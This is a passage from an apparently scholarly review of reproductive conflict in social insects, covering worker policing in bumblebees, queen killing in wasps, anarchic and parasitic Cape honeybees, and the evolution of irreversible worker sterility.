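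This leaves declining suppression as the most plausible explanation, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Across 13 observations of five queens, older queens laid fewer eggs per cell, but Almond and colleagues describe the evidence that the queens' pheromone also declines as circumstantial. Removing eggs made workers buzz their wings at the queen more often, by 2.3 buzzes an hour. The workers did not start laying sooner, although they should have if they judged her only by her eggs. However, her scent probably still indicated that she was fertile, and queens in these colonies responded to the losses by laying more.

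### Is bumblebee policing selfish?

After the competition point, workers lay most of the eggs but have few sons. Zanette and colleagues marked every bee in ten colonies and recorded which ones laid or ate eggs during 133.5 hours of observation and filming. Workers laid 69% of the eggs. Within 20 minutes, other bees had eaten 67% of the worker-laid eggs, and only 4% remained after two hours.

The queen did 49% of the egg-eating, workers seen laying did 28%, and other workers did 23%. The researchers estimated that 7% of worker-laid eggs escaped, which would make 13% of males the sons of workers. That estimate is rough, because eggs were eaten slightly faster on average than they were laid. But genetic tests gave similar figures of 10% for male larvae and 9% for adult males.

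Worker-laid eggs hatched almost as often as queen-laid male eggs in an incubator (58% versus 61%), so defects don't explain why they disappeared. Workers seem to recognize the queen's eggs by a mark she leaves on both the eggs and the wax cells around them. When Zanette and colleagues exchanged eggs between cells, workers destroyed all 24 cells that workers had built and filled, and 67% to 83% of the cells with a queen's egg, a queen's wax or both. Most of the destruction of cells with queen material was probably a response to handling and foreign scent, since workers destroyed only 33% of their own colony's cells after similar handling.

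Relatedness does not favour this policing, because the queen mates only once. An earlier experiment found that worker laying did the colony little or no harm, so efficiency is an unlikely explanation too. Zanette and colleagues therefore tested whether workers police selfishly, eating rivals' eggs to improve their own sons' prospects.

If so, workers that eat eggs should be fertile. The researchers found active ovaries in 17 of the 22 dissected workers they had seen eating eggs, and in 36 of the 96 they had not. Workers seen laying also ate more than twice as many eggs each as other workers, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.34). The other five egg-eaters had inactive ovaries. They may have been preparing to lay, as the researchers suggest, but a single dissection cannot show that.

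Zanette and colleagues conclude that policing in this species almost certainly began as selfish competition. The link with fertility makes this likely, but it does not explain which eggs the bees ate. A laying worker would gain more by replacing a brother (the queen's son) than a nephew (another worker's son), yet the researchers saw bees eat eggs only from cells that contained workers' eggs. The same problem arises in wasps.

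Policing also happens before the competition begins. Holland and colleagues put worker-laid eggs into ten colonies before and after the competition point and found that bees removed most of them at both stages. Before the competition point, 24% of eggs from the colony's own workers survived for 20 hours, compared with 15% of eggs from foreign workers. This early policing may protect the colony against intruders, which can lay eggs before the host workers do.

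### A bumblebee whose workers win

In *Bombus wilmattae*, a bumblebee from the mountains of southern Mexico and Guatemala, workers produce most of the males. Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) genotyped males from five colonies and found that an average of 85% were workers' sons (*Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*). Four to eight workers per colony were mothers of sampled males.

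At least four colonies had a living queen, and workers had laid the eggs that produced these males weeks before she died, so these were not the last males of orphaned colonies. Unusual relatedness does not explain the result either. Queens had an average of 1.21 effective mates, close to the single mating of *B. terrestris*, and workers' sons were common both in colonies with one father and in colonies with two. The study did not include observations of egg-laying or egg-eating, so it is unclear whether bees spare workers' eggs or whether a few workers also police their rivals.

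The contrast may be related to climate. In another tropical species, *B. atratus*, observations of egg-laying suggested that workers produce 90% of the males. In four temperate species that Huth-Schwarz and colleagues list, the workers' share ranges from 5% in *B. ignitus* to between 30% and 50% in *B. deuteronymus*. But two tropical species are too few to establish a pattern.

### When the queen's death pays

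Once a queen nears the end of her season, workers may gain more from her death than from her remaining offspring. The model by Almond and colleagues compares these gains. In the table, workers could rear 100 of their own males if the queen died. If she lived, she would produce equal numbers of sons and new queens, to whom she and the workers are both related by 0.5 on average.

| | Relatedness to workers' males | Gains from the queen's death if she would have produced fewer than |
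|---|---|---|
| Worker who is mother of all the males | 0.5 | 100 |
| Worker who does not lay | 0.375 | 75 |
| Queen | 0.25 | 50 |

When the queen has between 50 and 100 offspring left to produce, some workers would gain from her death but she would not. Below 50, her own inclusive fitness would also be higher if she died and left the nest to her daughters. The first row is an extreme case, because several workers usually lay. If ten workers produce equal shares of the males, each has an average relatedness of 0.39 to them, and the threshold for a laying worker falls from 100 to about 78.

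Bumblebee workers benefit when the queen dies early. Almond and colleagues removed queens from 34 colonies at different times and let 24 others die naturally. The earlier a colony lost its queen, the larger the share of males that workers produced. In each of the 17 colonies that lost their queens earliest, about 20 days after the switch, workers produced at least 35% of the males. The researchers inferred parentage from the dates on which males emerged, so the exact percentages are less certain than the trend.

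Annual wasps face the same conflict. Wenseleers and colleagues began watching tree wasp colonies in mid-June, when the colonies were starting to rear males and new queens. Workers already laid 35% of all eggs, and up to 94% in the largest colony. The queen and the workers each did about half of the egg-eating, and attacks stopped a fifth of workers' attempts to lay. Workers never attacked the queen in these colonies, but in some related species they kill her.

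The aerial yellowjacket, *Dolichovespula arenaria*, is one of these. Workers produce few males while the queen lives. Freiburger, Breed and Metcalf (2004), in *Mating frequency, within-colony relatedness and male production in a yellow jacket wasp*, found that about 94% of males were queens' sons. When the queen dies, workers no longer compete with her, and the bee-like policing of their eggs ends. If she mated once, even workers that don't lay eggs benefit, because they rear nephews instead of brothers. If she mated equally with two males, only workers that lay eggs benefit.

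Loope (2015) tested this prediction in *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp*. He filmed laboratory colonies continuously and collected mature wild colonies, where he inferred that workers had killed the queen if she was missing (UC Riverside, *Study spells out why some insects kill their mothers*, 2015). Workers were more closely related in colonies that had killed their queen than in colonies that had not.

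The pattern depended on how evenly the queen had used two males' sperm, as well as on how many males she had mated with. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because a second mating helps a queen survive. One weakness is that the killings were inferred, and a queen can die of other causes, but such deaths should obscure a link with relatedness more often than create one.

Researchers don't know how workers could detect relatedness. According to Choi, Loope suggests that scents vary more in colonies with several fathers. Bonckaert and colleagues found no such variation in the Saxon wasp. Similar evidence that workers of that species respond to the queen's mating did not hold up, so Loope's result needs to be repeated in other populations.

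Killing the queen too early can leave workers worse off because nobody can replace her. Workers can produce males but not new queens, and each new queen is worth 0.75 to workers with a single father. Suppose the queen would have produced 90 more offspring, half of them new queens, and that ten workers could share the production of 100 males after her death. Each laying worker would lose relatives worth 45 and gain males worth 39. If all 90 offspring were going to be males, they would be worth only 22.5 to each worker, and killing the queen would benefit the laying workers. An early death also stops the supply of new workers, which may leave too few to rear the 100 males.

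We would therefore expect workers to wait until the queen lays only male eggs. Aerial yellowjacket workers do not seem to wait, and they sometimes kill queens that are still producing daughters. Workers may be unable to tell which sex a queen is producing, and a single attacker can impose the loss on the whole colony.

Losing the queen can do great harm to colonies that would otherwise last for years. In *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, Giehr and Heinze (2021) report that *Temnothorax* workers drove out or killed their only queen shortly after hibernation. The colonies then had fewer workers and less brood, but the surviving workers produced males for several years. Workers expelled unrelated queens as well as related ones, so kinship does not seem to protect a queen.

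## How do anarchic honeybees and Cape bees escape control?

Bumblebee and wasp workers breed most when their queen is ageing or dead, but some honeybee workers breed under a healthy queen. Anarchic workers lay male eggs in their own colony, and their nestmates rear many of the sons. Parasitic Cape bee workers enter other colonies and produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, and those daughters can invade more colonies. Anarchy is so rare that biologists had to breed for it to study it properly, but Cape bee parasites destroy thousands of colonies a year.

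### Males above the excluder

Many beekeepers put a queen excluder between the lower and upper boxes of a hive. Workers can pass through this grid but the larger queen cannot, so the upper combs normally contain honey and no brood. In the early 1990s, Oldroyd and three colleagues in Australia asked beekeepers whether they had ever seen brood above an excluder. According to The Wire, a beekeeper in Ipswich, Queensland, reported an otherwise normal colony with brood in more than 100 drone cells above the excluder.

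Genetic tests showed that the colony had one queen and that workers were the mothers of all 49 pupae tested. So a second queen had not laid these eggs, and workers had not carried them up from below. Daughters of a single father had produced 48 of the pupae. In a second Australian colony, one father's daughters produced at least 84% of the workers' sons.

Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002), in *Anarchy in the UK*, analysed a colony of about 30,000 workers from Widnes, England. Its queen had a paint mark from an earlier year, so a recent gap between queens could not explain why workers were laying. The researchers used 17 genetic markers to identify workers' sons. A worker passes her father's version of a marker to half of her sons, and if the queen lacks that version, any male carrying it is not the queen's son. With n markers for which the queen lacks the father's version, the chance of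 recognising a worker's son is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which averaged 99.2% in this colony.

Of 96 male pupae from above the excluder, 95 were definitely workers' sons. The other one probably was too, since the method had a 54% chance of failing to identify at least one worker's son in a sample of that size. At least 11 of 24 males from below the excluder, where the queen was laying, were also workers' sons, so the excluder had not caused the workers' reproduction.

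The Widnes queen had mated with about 16 males, and daughters of at least eight of them had sons. One father's daughters made up 2% of the workers but produced 36% of the males that the researchers could trace to a particular father's daughters, while another's made up 13% of the workers and produced 3%. These differences between half-sisters in one hive suggest that workers inherit the tendency to lay eggs partly from their fathers. The number of fathers whose daughters had sons suggests that the queen passed on some of it as well.

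### Active ovaries and acceptable eggs

A worker in a colony with a queen can have sons only if her ovaries become active despite the scents of the queen and brood, and her eggs escape removal. If her ovaries are active but her eggs are not acceptable, she loses nearly all of them, and being able to produce acceptable eggs doesn't help her if she never lays. If 1% of workers had each ability and the two were independent, only one worker in 10,000 would have both.

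Oldroyd and Osborne bred for anarchy by inseminating queens with sperm from anarchic workers' sons. More of the resulting workers had developed ovaries, and more of the worker-laid eggs survived. In colonies with both anarchic and normal fathers, the results also depended on the queen's genes and on the other workers. Oldroyd and Beekman (2008), in *Effects of Selection for Honey Bee Worker Reproduction on Foraging Traits*, report that about a third of ten-day-old workers in the selected line have active ovaries when a queen is present. The figure for ordinary colonies is about 0.07%.

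Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, compared the survival of queen-laid eggs, anarchic workers' eggs and ordinary workers' eggs in both normal and anarchic colonies. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs lasted more than two hours. Anarchic workers' eggs survived much better, and in some trials they survived as well as queen-laid eggs. Anarchic colonies were also more tolerant of worker-laid eggs from any source, so an anarchic worker's success depends partly on lax policing by her nestmates.

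Oi and colleagues note that anarchic workers make more of the queen compound 9-HDA in their mandibular glands. Their eggs also carry queen-like esters, which may help protect the eggs but do not seem to be enough on their own.

The protection also seems to depend on whether the eggs come from a colony with a queen. In an Australian experiment, researchers split each of two anarchic colonies into a half with a queen and a half without one, then moved 420 eggs from each kind of half into normal colonies. Workers there were slow to remove eggs from the halves with a queen, but removed eggs from the queenless halves almost as fast as ordinary workers' eggs (P = 0.06 for the difference). Queenless workers may lay too many eggs a day to mark them all, or their glands may stop making the mark.

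The search for genes has focused on the ovaries. In *A role for apoptosis in worker sterility*, Oldroyd and Vergoz (2014) found that the activity of the gene *Anarchy* predicted with almost 90% accuracy whether a worker's ovaries were active. The gene might control the ovaries, but its activity could equally result from their condition. Neither possibility would explain how the workers' eggs escape removal.

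### Why anarchy stays rare

Only about one honeybee colony in 1,000 to 10,000 is anarchic. Ratnieks had seen just one other case before Widnes, in 18 years of inspecting more than 1,000 colonies with excluders. Successful cheating on a small scale may be more common. The Wire describes a study by Beekman, Oldroyd and colleagues in which workers produced as many as 4–6% of males, far above the usual estimate of 0.1% but much less than the roughly half that Châline and colleagues found below the excluder.

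The two-mate threshold also determines whether anarchic workers benefit as a group, but here it counts only the fathers whose daughters lay. In the Ipswich colony, nearly all the workers' sons came from one father's daughters, who were therefore more closely related to those males than to the queen's sons (0.25). If the daughters of more than two fathers share the laying equally, they are more closely related to the queen's sons. In Widnes, even workers from the most successful paternal line had an average relatedness of only 0.215 to the workers' sons, so as a group they would have done better if no worker had laid.

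Their father did benefit. A male normally passes no genes to the males of his mate's colony, because the queen's sons have no father. If his daughters produced 36% of the workers' sons, and workers produced 46% of all the males, about 8% of the males would inherit any given gene from him. Genes for anarchy can therefore spread through fathers even when the workers that carry them do not benefit overall.

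Châline and colleagues suggest that other genes that restore control should spread in response, since anarchy harms most members of the colony. This is plausible, but each worker still has an incentive to produce sons, because she is related to them by 0.5. Anarchy probably also stays rare because it makes colonies less productive.

Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd raised anarchic and normal workers in the same colonies and found that the anarchic ones worked at a slightly but significantly lower rate (*Measuring the cost of worker reproduction in honeybees*, 2004). Oldroyd and Beekman added 2,000 workers of each kind to a normal colony in January and repeated the experiment with another colony in November. Among the earliest foragers, anarchic workers started at an average age of 13.4 days in January, compared with 9.9 days for normal workers. In November the ages were 8.3 and 7.3 days. Once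 they were foraging, anarchic workers collected loads similar to those of normal workers.

Anarchic workers may also provide less care for the brood. Thompson, Kucharski and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a molecular definition of worker sterility*, found that two genes for royal jelly proteins were less active in the heads of anarchic workers, which fits their tendency to avoid caring for larvae. None of these differences alone looks large enough to destroy a colony, but together they could reduce its chance of surviving and producing swarms. The differences were also found in a selectively bred line, so some of the harm could be a side effect of breeding within a small population.

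### Daughters without fathers

An anarchic worker's sons cannot lay eggs, so her family still depends on a queen to produce the next workers. Cape bee workers don't need a queen for this because they can produce females without mating. Cape bees, *Apis mellifera capensis*, are a subspecies from the far south of South Africa. George William Onions, a hobbyist beekeeper, discovered the workers' ability about a century ago, but many people doubted him. In 1983, Savitri Verma and Friedrich Ruttner published microscope evidence of how the workers do it.

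As an egg develops, its genetic material divides into four nuclei, each with one set of chromosomes. Three are normally lost, and the fourth either develops into a male on its own or fuses with a sperm to produce a female. Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues (2018) explain in *Viable Triploid Honey Bees (Apis mellifera capensis) Are Reliably Produced* that in thelytoky, two of the four nuclei fuse as if one were a sperm. These two usually carry opposite members of each chromosome pair, so a daughter keeps both versions of most of her mother's genes, usually including the two different versions of the sex-determining gene that she needs to be female.

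More than 99% of the eggs laid by Cape workers develop this way, compared with less than 1% of worker-laid eggs in other subspecies, according to Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. Cape workers also have 10 to 20 ovarioles, while workers of other subspecies have 1 to 5. Parasitic Cape workers can live for three to five months instead of about six weeks.

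Thelytoky greatly increases what a worker can gain by laying eggs. All her daughter's genes come from her, so her relatedness to that daughter is close to 1. If the queen has ten mates, the worker's relatedness to the queen's daughters is 0.3. Replacing one of them with her own daughter raises her relatedness to the brood by 0.7, whereas an ordinary worker that replaces a brother with a son gains 0.25. A Cape worker's daughter can even become a queen. Wallberg and colleagues cite estimates that workers mother 40–60% of the young queens that Cape colonies rear while swarming.

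A worker that enters a colony of another subspecies has even less reason for restraint, because the brood she displaces is unrelated to her. If the colony dies, she loses her own offspring and a place to rear them, but no other relatives.

In their own colonies, most Cape workers do not lay while the queen is present, and some of those that do lay lose their eggs to policing. In *Egg laying and egg removal by workers are positively correlated*, Pirk, Neumann and Hepburn (2002) tested 240 queen-laid and 240 worker-laid eggs in Cape colonies with a queen. The worker-laid eggs disappeared significantly faster, and colonies whose workers laid more eggs also removed more. The Wire's description of Cape workers' eggs as chemically indistinguishable from the queen's therefore seems too strong.

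### How parasites take over

Cape bees mainly parasitize colonies of *A. m. scutellata*, the subspecies north of their range. A parasite that settles in a colony begins to make queen-like secretions in several glands. The host workers treat her as a queen and feed her protein-rich food that helps her ovaries develop. She becomes reproductively active in about 6.5 days on average.

In 2002, Martin and colleagues reported that parasites activate their ovaries even in host colonies with a queen, and that their eggs evade policing. The host workers then rear more parasites. Queen excluders can make this easier because they let parasites start a brood nest in the upper box, out of the host queen's reach. The host queen usually dies during the takeover, and according to The Wire, the parasites may attack her. *Attack of the dark clones* (Patterson Rosa, Eimanifar and colleagues, 2021) explains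 that laying workers cannot match a queen's egg output, so the colony dwindles and dies.

Host queens still have some power over parasitic workers. In *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018) expected parasites to become queen-like whether or not the host colony had a queen, but they found a large difference between parasites collected from infested colonies with and without queens.

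| | Host queen present (28 parasites) | Host queen absent (36 parasites) |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites with active ovaries | 11% | 100% |
| Share of 9-ODA in the six mandibular compounds measured | 8% | 66% |

Parasites from queenless colonies also had about five times as much activity in a gene for the enzyme that helps convert 9-HDA into 9-ODA, the main compound in the queen's mandibular pheromone. Mumoki and colleagues conclude that the host queen's pheromone suppresses both the parasites' ovaries and their queen-like scent.

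That conclusion is plausible, but a field survey cannot establish it. The parasites in colonies with a queen may have arrived more recently, and the other colonies may have lost their queens because their parasites were already fertile. The result does suggest that Martin and colleagues' finding applies to only some of the parasites in a colony with a queen. A minority could still be enough for a takeover. If 11% of 100 parasites were fertile, 11 would be laying eggs that could develop into more parasites.

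The suppression is also hard to reconcile with the honest signal hypothesis. A parasite has no relatives among the host queen's brood, and her eggs have a good chance of surviving, so she would seem to gain by laying immediately. One explanation is that she still has a response that evolved in Cape colonies, where restraint was usually beneficial.

The Cape bee also provides some support for an arms race. Cape queens produce more pheromone than queens of other subspecies, so a parasite in a foreign colony encounters a weaker scent than she would at home. The queen control hypothesis predicts this combination of strong-smelling queens and resistant workers. However, the evidence comes from one unusual subspecies and does not show whether queens or workers changed first.

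### One worker's descendants

Parasitic Cape bees have been invading *A. m. scutellata* colonies on a large scale since 1990. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, report that all the parasites in that subspecies' range descend from a single worker. Her lineage covers about 275,000 square kilometres of north-eastern South Africa and destroys thousands of colonies a year.

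Competition between parasites probably explains why one lineage prevailed. Cape workers differ genetically in how readily they dominate others, and the first parasite to develop a queen-like scent can suppress her rivals as well as the host workers. Her daughters inherit nearly the same combination of genes. In anarchic bees, by contrast, each generation mixes the genes of a queen and a male, so if anarchy requires several genes, mating with ordinary bees will tend to separate them.

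Biologists call the lineage a pseudo-clone because its members are not perfect copies. Chromosomes can exchange segments before two nuclei fuse, so a daughter sometimes loses one of her mother's two versions of a gene.

### Which gene causes thelytoky?

Crosses between Cape bees and a European subspecies suggested that a single recessive gene controls thelytoky, so a worker would need two copies of the Cape version. Researchers first traced the gene to chromosome 13 and proposed that a deletion of nine DNA letters caused thelytoky. A later study could not confirm the link and found the same deletion in subspecies without thelytoky.

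Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of ten Cape bees with those of 20 bees from two other African subspecies. Of about six million variable sites, only 45 differed completely between the two groups. These 45 were associated with the hormone receptor gene *Ethr* on chromosome 1 and with three little-known genes on chromosome 11. Both leading candidates for the thelytoky gene come from these regions.

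In 2019, Aumer and colleagues proposed *GB46427*, which lies close to *Ethr* on chromosome 1, and suggested that changing one amino acid in its protein was enough to cause thelytoky. In 2020, Yagound and colleagues instead proposed *GB45239*, one of the three genes on chromosome 11. They crossed Cape bees with *A. m. scutellata*, crossed the hybrids back to Cape bees and looked for DNA that the offspring inherited together with thelytoky.

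Such a backcross is more informative than a comparison between subspecies. Cape bees differ from neighbouring subspecies in colour, ovaries and scent as well as thelytoky, so a gene for any one of these traits can look like a gene for all of them. In a backcross, offspring inherit genes on different chromosomes independently, so researchers can separate the genes' effects.

Later work also weakens the case for chromosome 1. Patterson Rosa and colleagues analysed 464 South African bees and found that markers close to *GB46427* were strongly associated with body colour. They also cite a follow-up study of the chromosome 1 locus, which found that a neighbouring gene varied with subspecies and colour but had no apparent effect on thelytoky. They did not measure thelytoky themselves, and their data contained no variants in the coding part of *GB46427*, so they could not directly test the change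 Aumer and colleagues proposed. *GB45239* is the better-supported candidate, but altering each gene in living bees would be a more decisive test.

Even if one gene causes thelytoky, it probably does not account for parasitism as a whole. Wallberg and colleagues found strongly differentiated sites on 13 of the honeybee's 16 chromosomes. Patterson Rosa and colleagues linked the number of ovarioles to a region of chromosome 7, and neither candidate gene for thelytoky is on that chromosome. A worker that produced daughters but had an ordinary worker's ovaries and scent would be a much less effective parasite.

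### Host resistance

Host workers sometimes attack and eject parasites. Neumann and Pirk tested whether colonies get better at this with experience. They added 150 newly emerged workers to each of four *A. m. scutellata* colonies of about 3,000 bees: 50 from the parasitic lineage, 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 unrelated workers of the colony's own subspecies. After ten days they removed the survivors, waited 36 hours and introduced new workers of the same three kinds.

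| Introduced workers | Average daily loss, first round | Average daily loss, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic lineage | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary Cape bees | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Host subspecies | 13.8% | 21.3% |

Most of the Cape workers disappeared before they could have activated their ovaries. The colonies may have learned the parasites' scent during the first round, which should be particularly easy because the parasites are near-clones and smell alike. But the survival analysis showed that the colonies also removed workers of their own subspecies faster in the second round, so they may have become more hostile to strangers in general. Because no colony went through the second round without the first, changes in the weather or in the colonies themselves could also have contributed.

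This kind of resistance evidently does not save every colony. Natural parasites may arrive as older bees, in larger numbers or when a colony is already weak. The host queen's condition could also matter, since some queens survive an infestation, but according to Mumoki and colleagues, researchers are still investigating why.

### Why the lineage has not destroyed itself

A parasite that kills every colony it infests can persist if each colony passes it on to at least one other, on average, before dying. The lineage would spread if 100 infested colonies led to 110 new infestations, but would decline if they led to only 90, however many offspring the parasites had inside each colony.

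Cape parasites spread more easily because they live long enough to leave a dying colony and enter another, and because apiaries provide many potential hosts close together. Most African honeybee colonies live outside apiaries, so wild swarms may also help replace the hosts that die.

When different parasitic lineages competed within a host colony, selection there would not have favoured restraint, because a worker that delayed laying to keep the colony alive would have lost out to faster rivals, and the colony would have died anyway. Now that the parasites are nearly identical, they would all benefit if their hosts lasted longer and infected more colonies, but they have few genetic differences for selection to act on.

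The same lack of variation could eventually help the hosts, which reproduce sexually and can combine different genes for resistance. There was little sign of this by 2019, when Neumann and Pirk described a lineage that had been killing colonies for almost 30 years.

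## When does worker sterility become irreversible?

Anarchic and Cape honeybee workers can escape reproductive control because they still have ovaries. Fire ant workers have none, so they cannot lay eggs even if their queen dies and no other ant stops them. Their sterility is irreversible for the individual worker, but perhaps not for the species, because queens still carry the genes for making ovaries. Whether a species with sterile workers could return to solitary life is a separate question.

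### Four grades of incapacity

| State of the workers | What they can still produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ovaries inactive while a queen is present | Sons, and daughters if they mate | Buff-tailed bumblebee, *Harpegnathos* |
| Unable to mate | Sons | Most honeybees |
| Eggs cannot develop | At most, eggs that nestmates eat | *Atta* leafcutter ants |
| No ovaries | No eggs | The ants *Solenopsis* (which include fire ants), *Pheidole*, *Monomorium* and *Linepithema*; the stingless bees *Frieseomelitta* and *Duckeola* |

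The examples in the last two rows come from Wenseleers and colleagues, whose evidence for *Atta* was a colleague's unpublished observation. A worker that lays food eggs may still be able to reproduce, since workers of some ants, such as the yellow crazy ant, lay both food eggs and viable male eggs.

A honeybee worker's ovaries are permanently reduced, but their inactivity is reversible. *Sequence and Expression Characteristics of Long Noncoding RNAs* explains that each ovary of a young female larva has the beginnings of 150 to 200 ovarioles. A queen keeps nearly all of them, but in a worker larva most die, typically leaving two to 12. Duncan, Hyink and Dearden (2016), in *Notch signalling mediates reproductive constraint in the adult worker honeybee*, found that chemically blocking Notch, a signalling pathway between cells, could activate workers' ovaries despite the queen's pheromone. Losing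 the queen had a similar effect on the pathway, as Notch protein disappeared from the part of the ovary where eggs begin to form.

*Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classified 546 ant species by which offspring workers can physically produce. Workers were completely sterile in 42% of the species, could produce only males in 47% and could produce both sexes in 11%. But in 95% of the species with suitable data, workers had no offspring in normal colonies, so most workers that can breed do not while they have a queen.

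The 42% figure seems high, because *Sex- and caste-specific developmental responses to juvenile hormone in an ant* (Brülhart, Süß and colleagues, 2024) counts only ten ant genera in which workers have lost their reproductive organs. Both figures could be right, since some of these genera, such as *Pheidole*, contain many species. Turner and colleagues also counted workers as sterile if they had ovaries but could not produce offspring, and they inferred whether workers were sterile in some species from other species in the same genus.

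### How development removes fertility

In a queen ant's developing egg, a protein called Vasa and RNA from the gene *nanos* collect at the rear end. They help organise the embryo and form its germ cells, which later produce eggs or sperm. Khila and Abouheif (2008), in *Reproductive constraint is a developmental mechanism that maintains social harmony*, found that these molecules were often out of place in workers' eggs and that the resulting embryos had severe defects. Such eggs can still be full of fat and feed the colony. Their value as food may be why workers in most ant species have kept their ovaries.

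*Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* describes misplaced Vasa in many but not all of the eggs of Florida carpenter ant workers, which reduces the number of viable sons they can produce. *Sequence and expression pattern of the germ line marker vasa* reports that in species whose workers lay both reproductive and food eggs, the molecules stay at the rear of only the reproductive eggs. The misplacement could therefore be part of how workers make food eggs, and not simply a fault in reproductive ones.

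Khila and Abouheif (2010), in *Evaluating the role of reproductive constraints in ant social evolution*, propose that selection favoured such defects because they prevent conflict within the colony. Biologists often assume instead that the defects accumulated after workers had stopped breeding. The genes involved are unlikely to have decayed, because queens need working versions of them. But mutations could still have disrupted how workers use these genes, and the developmental evidence does not show whether this happened before or after workers stopped breeding.

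Among species whose workers have no ovaries, sterility becomes irreversible at different stages of development. In the stingless bee *Frieseomelitta varia*, a worker's ovaries begin to form but die completely while she is a pupa (de Paula Freitas, Lourenço and colleagues, 2020, *The nuclear and mitochondrial genomes of Frieseomelitta varia*). Pharaoh ant workers (*Monomorium pharaonis*) may never start to form ovaries. *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment* cites an experiment in which a substitute for juvenile hormone made worker larvae grow larger and develop many queen-like features, but not ovaries. A likely reason is that worker embryos lack the germ cells from which ovaries develop.

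Workers of the ant *Cardiocondyla obscurior* also lack ovaries. The mother probably determines her daughters' caste, and researchers can tell future queens from future workers before they hatch. Brülhart and colleagues treated embryos and larvae with juvenile hormone or its substitute and found no effect on the proportion that became queens. The result is convincing for larvae but weaker for the youngest eggs, because the researchers treated or handled 570 female eggs less than a day old but measured only 53 adults from them, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

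A recent hypothesis is that transposable elements called PLEs may have once suppressed workers' ovaries and become unnecessary when the ovaries disappeared. *Transposable elements as evolutionary catalysts of ant macrodiversity* reports that ants with fully sterile workers have fewer PLEs, which can destroy the ovaries of a fruit fly. The obvious test would be to compare PLE activity in active and inactive worker ovaries, but nobody has done this yet.

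### The point of no return

In the early 1970s, the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that social evolution has a point of no return, where a highly social species has accumulated so many interdependent adaptations that it cannot go back to solitary life. In 2005, Wilson and Bert Hölldobler wrote that a species usually reaches this point when its workers become anatomically different from its queens.

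The record of past losses of sociality fits this idea. *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* reports that sociality evolved three times in the halictine bees, around 20 to 22 million years ago, and has since been lost as many as 12 times. There are no known losses in ants, termites, vespid wasps or the group that includes honeybees and bumblebees, all of which have been social for more than 65 million years. But four groups are a small sample, and the effects of age, complexity and worker anatomy are difficult to separate.

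Boomsma's more specific version starts from the founding pair's lifetime commitment, which keeps helpers as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own offspring. If helping is consistently more productive than breeding alone, selection can favour helpers whose caste is fixed before adulthood and who never mate. In Boomsma's view, the change becomes irreversible for the lineage when whole cohorts of offspring develop this way, and the colony is then a new kind of organism.

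These workers can still have ovaries. Honeybees are past Boomsma's point of no return even though workers sometimes have sons, and workers in other species lost their ovaries only after passing it. Boomsma also holds that permanent castes did not evolve from flexible societies like those of paper wasps, in which a helper may later breed. Wilson and Hölldobler's version does not depend on lifetime commitment, and it allows for a flexible ancestor.

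Bourke doubts that the ancestors of colonies with permanent castes were always closed to outside mates. A worker that mates with an outsider and replaces her mother raises offspring instead of siblings. Both are related to her by 0.5, so she gains nothing while her mother is productive. But the ability to mate becomes valuable if her mother dies. Suppose a queen has a 30% chance of dying early and all her workers are equally likely to succeed her. A worker's chance of inheriting the nest is 6% in a colony of five but only 0.006% in a colony of 5,000. Bourke therefore expects workers to keep the ability to mate until colonies become large, which would make closure a result of the transition and not a condition for it.

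The evidence for lifetime commitment is also open to interpretation. An earlier study inferred that all eight origins of sociality it examined in ants, bees and wasps occurred in species whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that this would be unsurprising if most ancestral species mated once anyway, just as it is unsurprising that all eight were haplodiploid. Replying to a different model, Boomsma (2025) argues in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that multiple mating is rare in several groups of bees and wasps with simpler societies. That makes models of multiple mating less relevant to how sociality arose, but it also strengthens the objection that single mating need not have been the cause.

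### Bumblebee workers that mate

Bumblebees only partly fit Boomsma's conditions. Their castes differ before adulthood, but workers still have a complete sperm receptacle 25 to 40 million years after those castes evolved. In *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism*, Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues (2023) artificially inseminated 30 workers and 30 queens of the buff-tailed bumblebee to test whether the workers' receptacle functions. Daughters emerged in 25 of the workers' colonies and 27 of the queens', and genetic tests confirmed that the workers' daughters had fathers. Some worker-founded colonies completed the life cycle, but they averaged only 14 workers and four new queens, compared with 137 and 39 in colonies founded by queens.

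Workers could also mate naturally, but only when kept alone or prevented from touching a laying queen. After seven days alone, 31 of 90 workers mated when given the chance, compared with none of 90 kept in their own colonies. In another test, 29 of 90 workers mated when wire mesh separated them from a queen, while none of 90 that could touch a laying queen did.

These results show that an early difference in caste does not necessarily remove the ability to mate, but not that workers use this ability in nature. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that mated workers might take over wild colonies that lose their queen early, which would explain why the receptacle has persisted. If this never happens, bumblebee workers could still be unmated for life in practice, as Boomsma's account requires.

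### What would count as a reversal?

A return to solitary life would contradict Wilson's version most directly. Some parasitic ants have come closer to this by losing their workers. Heinze, Buschinger and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding*, found that workers were lost at least three times in *Myrmoxenus*. A queen of this genus kills the queen of a *Temnothorax* colony and has the host workers rear her young. She needs no workers of her own but still depends on a colony, so she has not returned to solitary life.

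In Boomsma's version, a reversal would mean workers regaining the ability to mate and breed. Turner and colleagues estimate that ant workers have lost the ability to reproduce sexually about 16 times and regained it about five times. They also estimate that complete sterility has evolved 17 times and disappeared 20 times. Sterility can disappear more often than it evolves because one ancestral species with sterile workers can have several descendant species whose workers each regain fertility.

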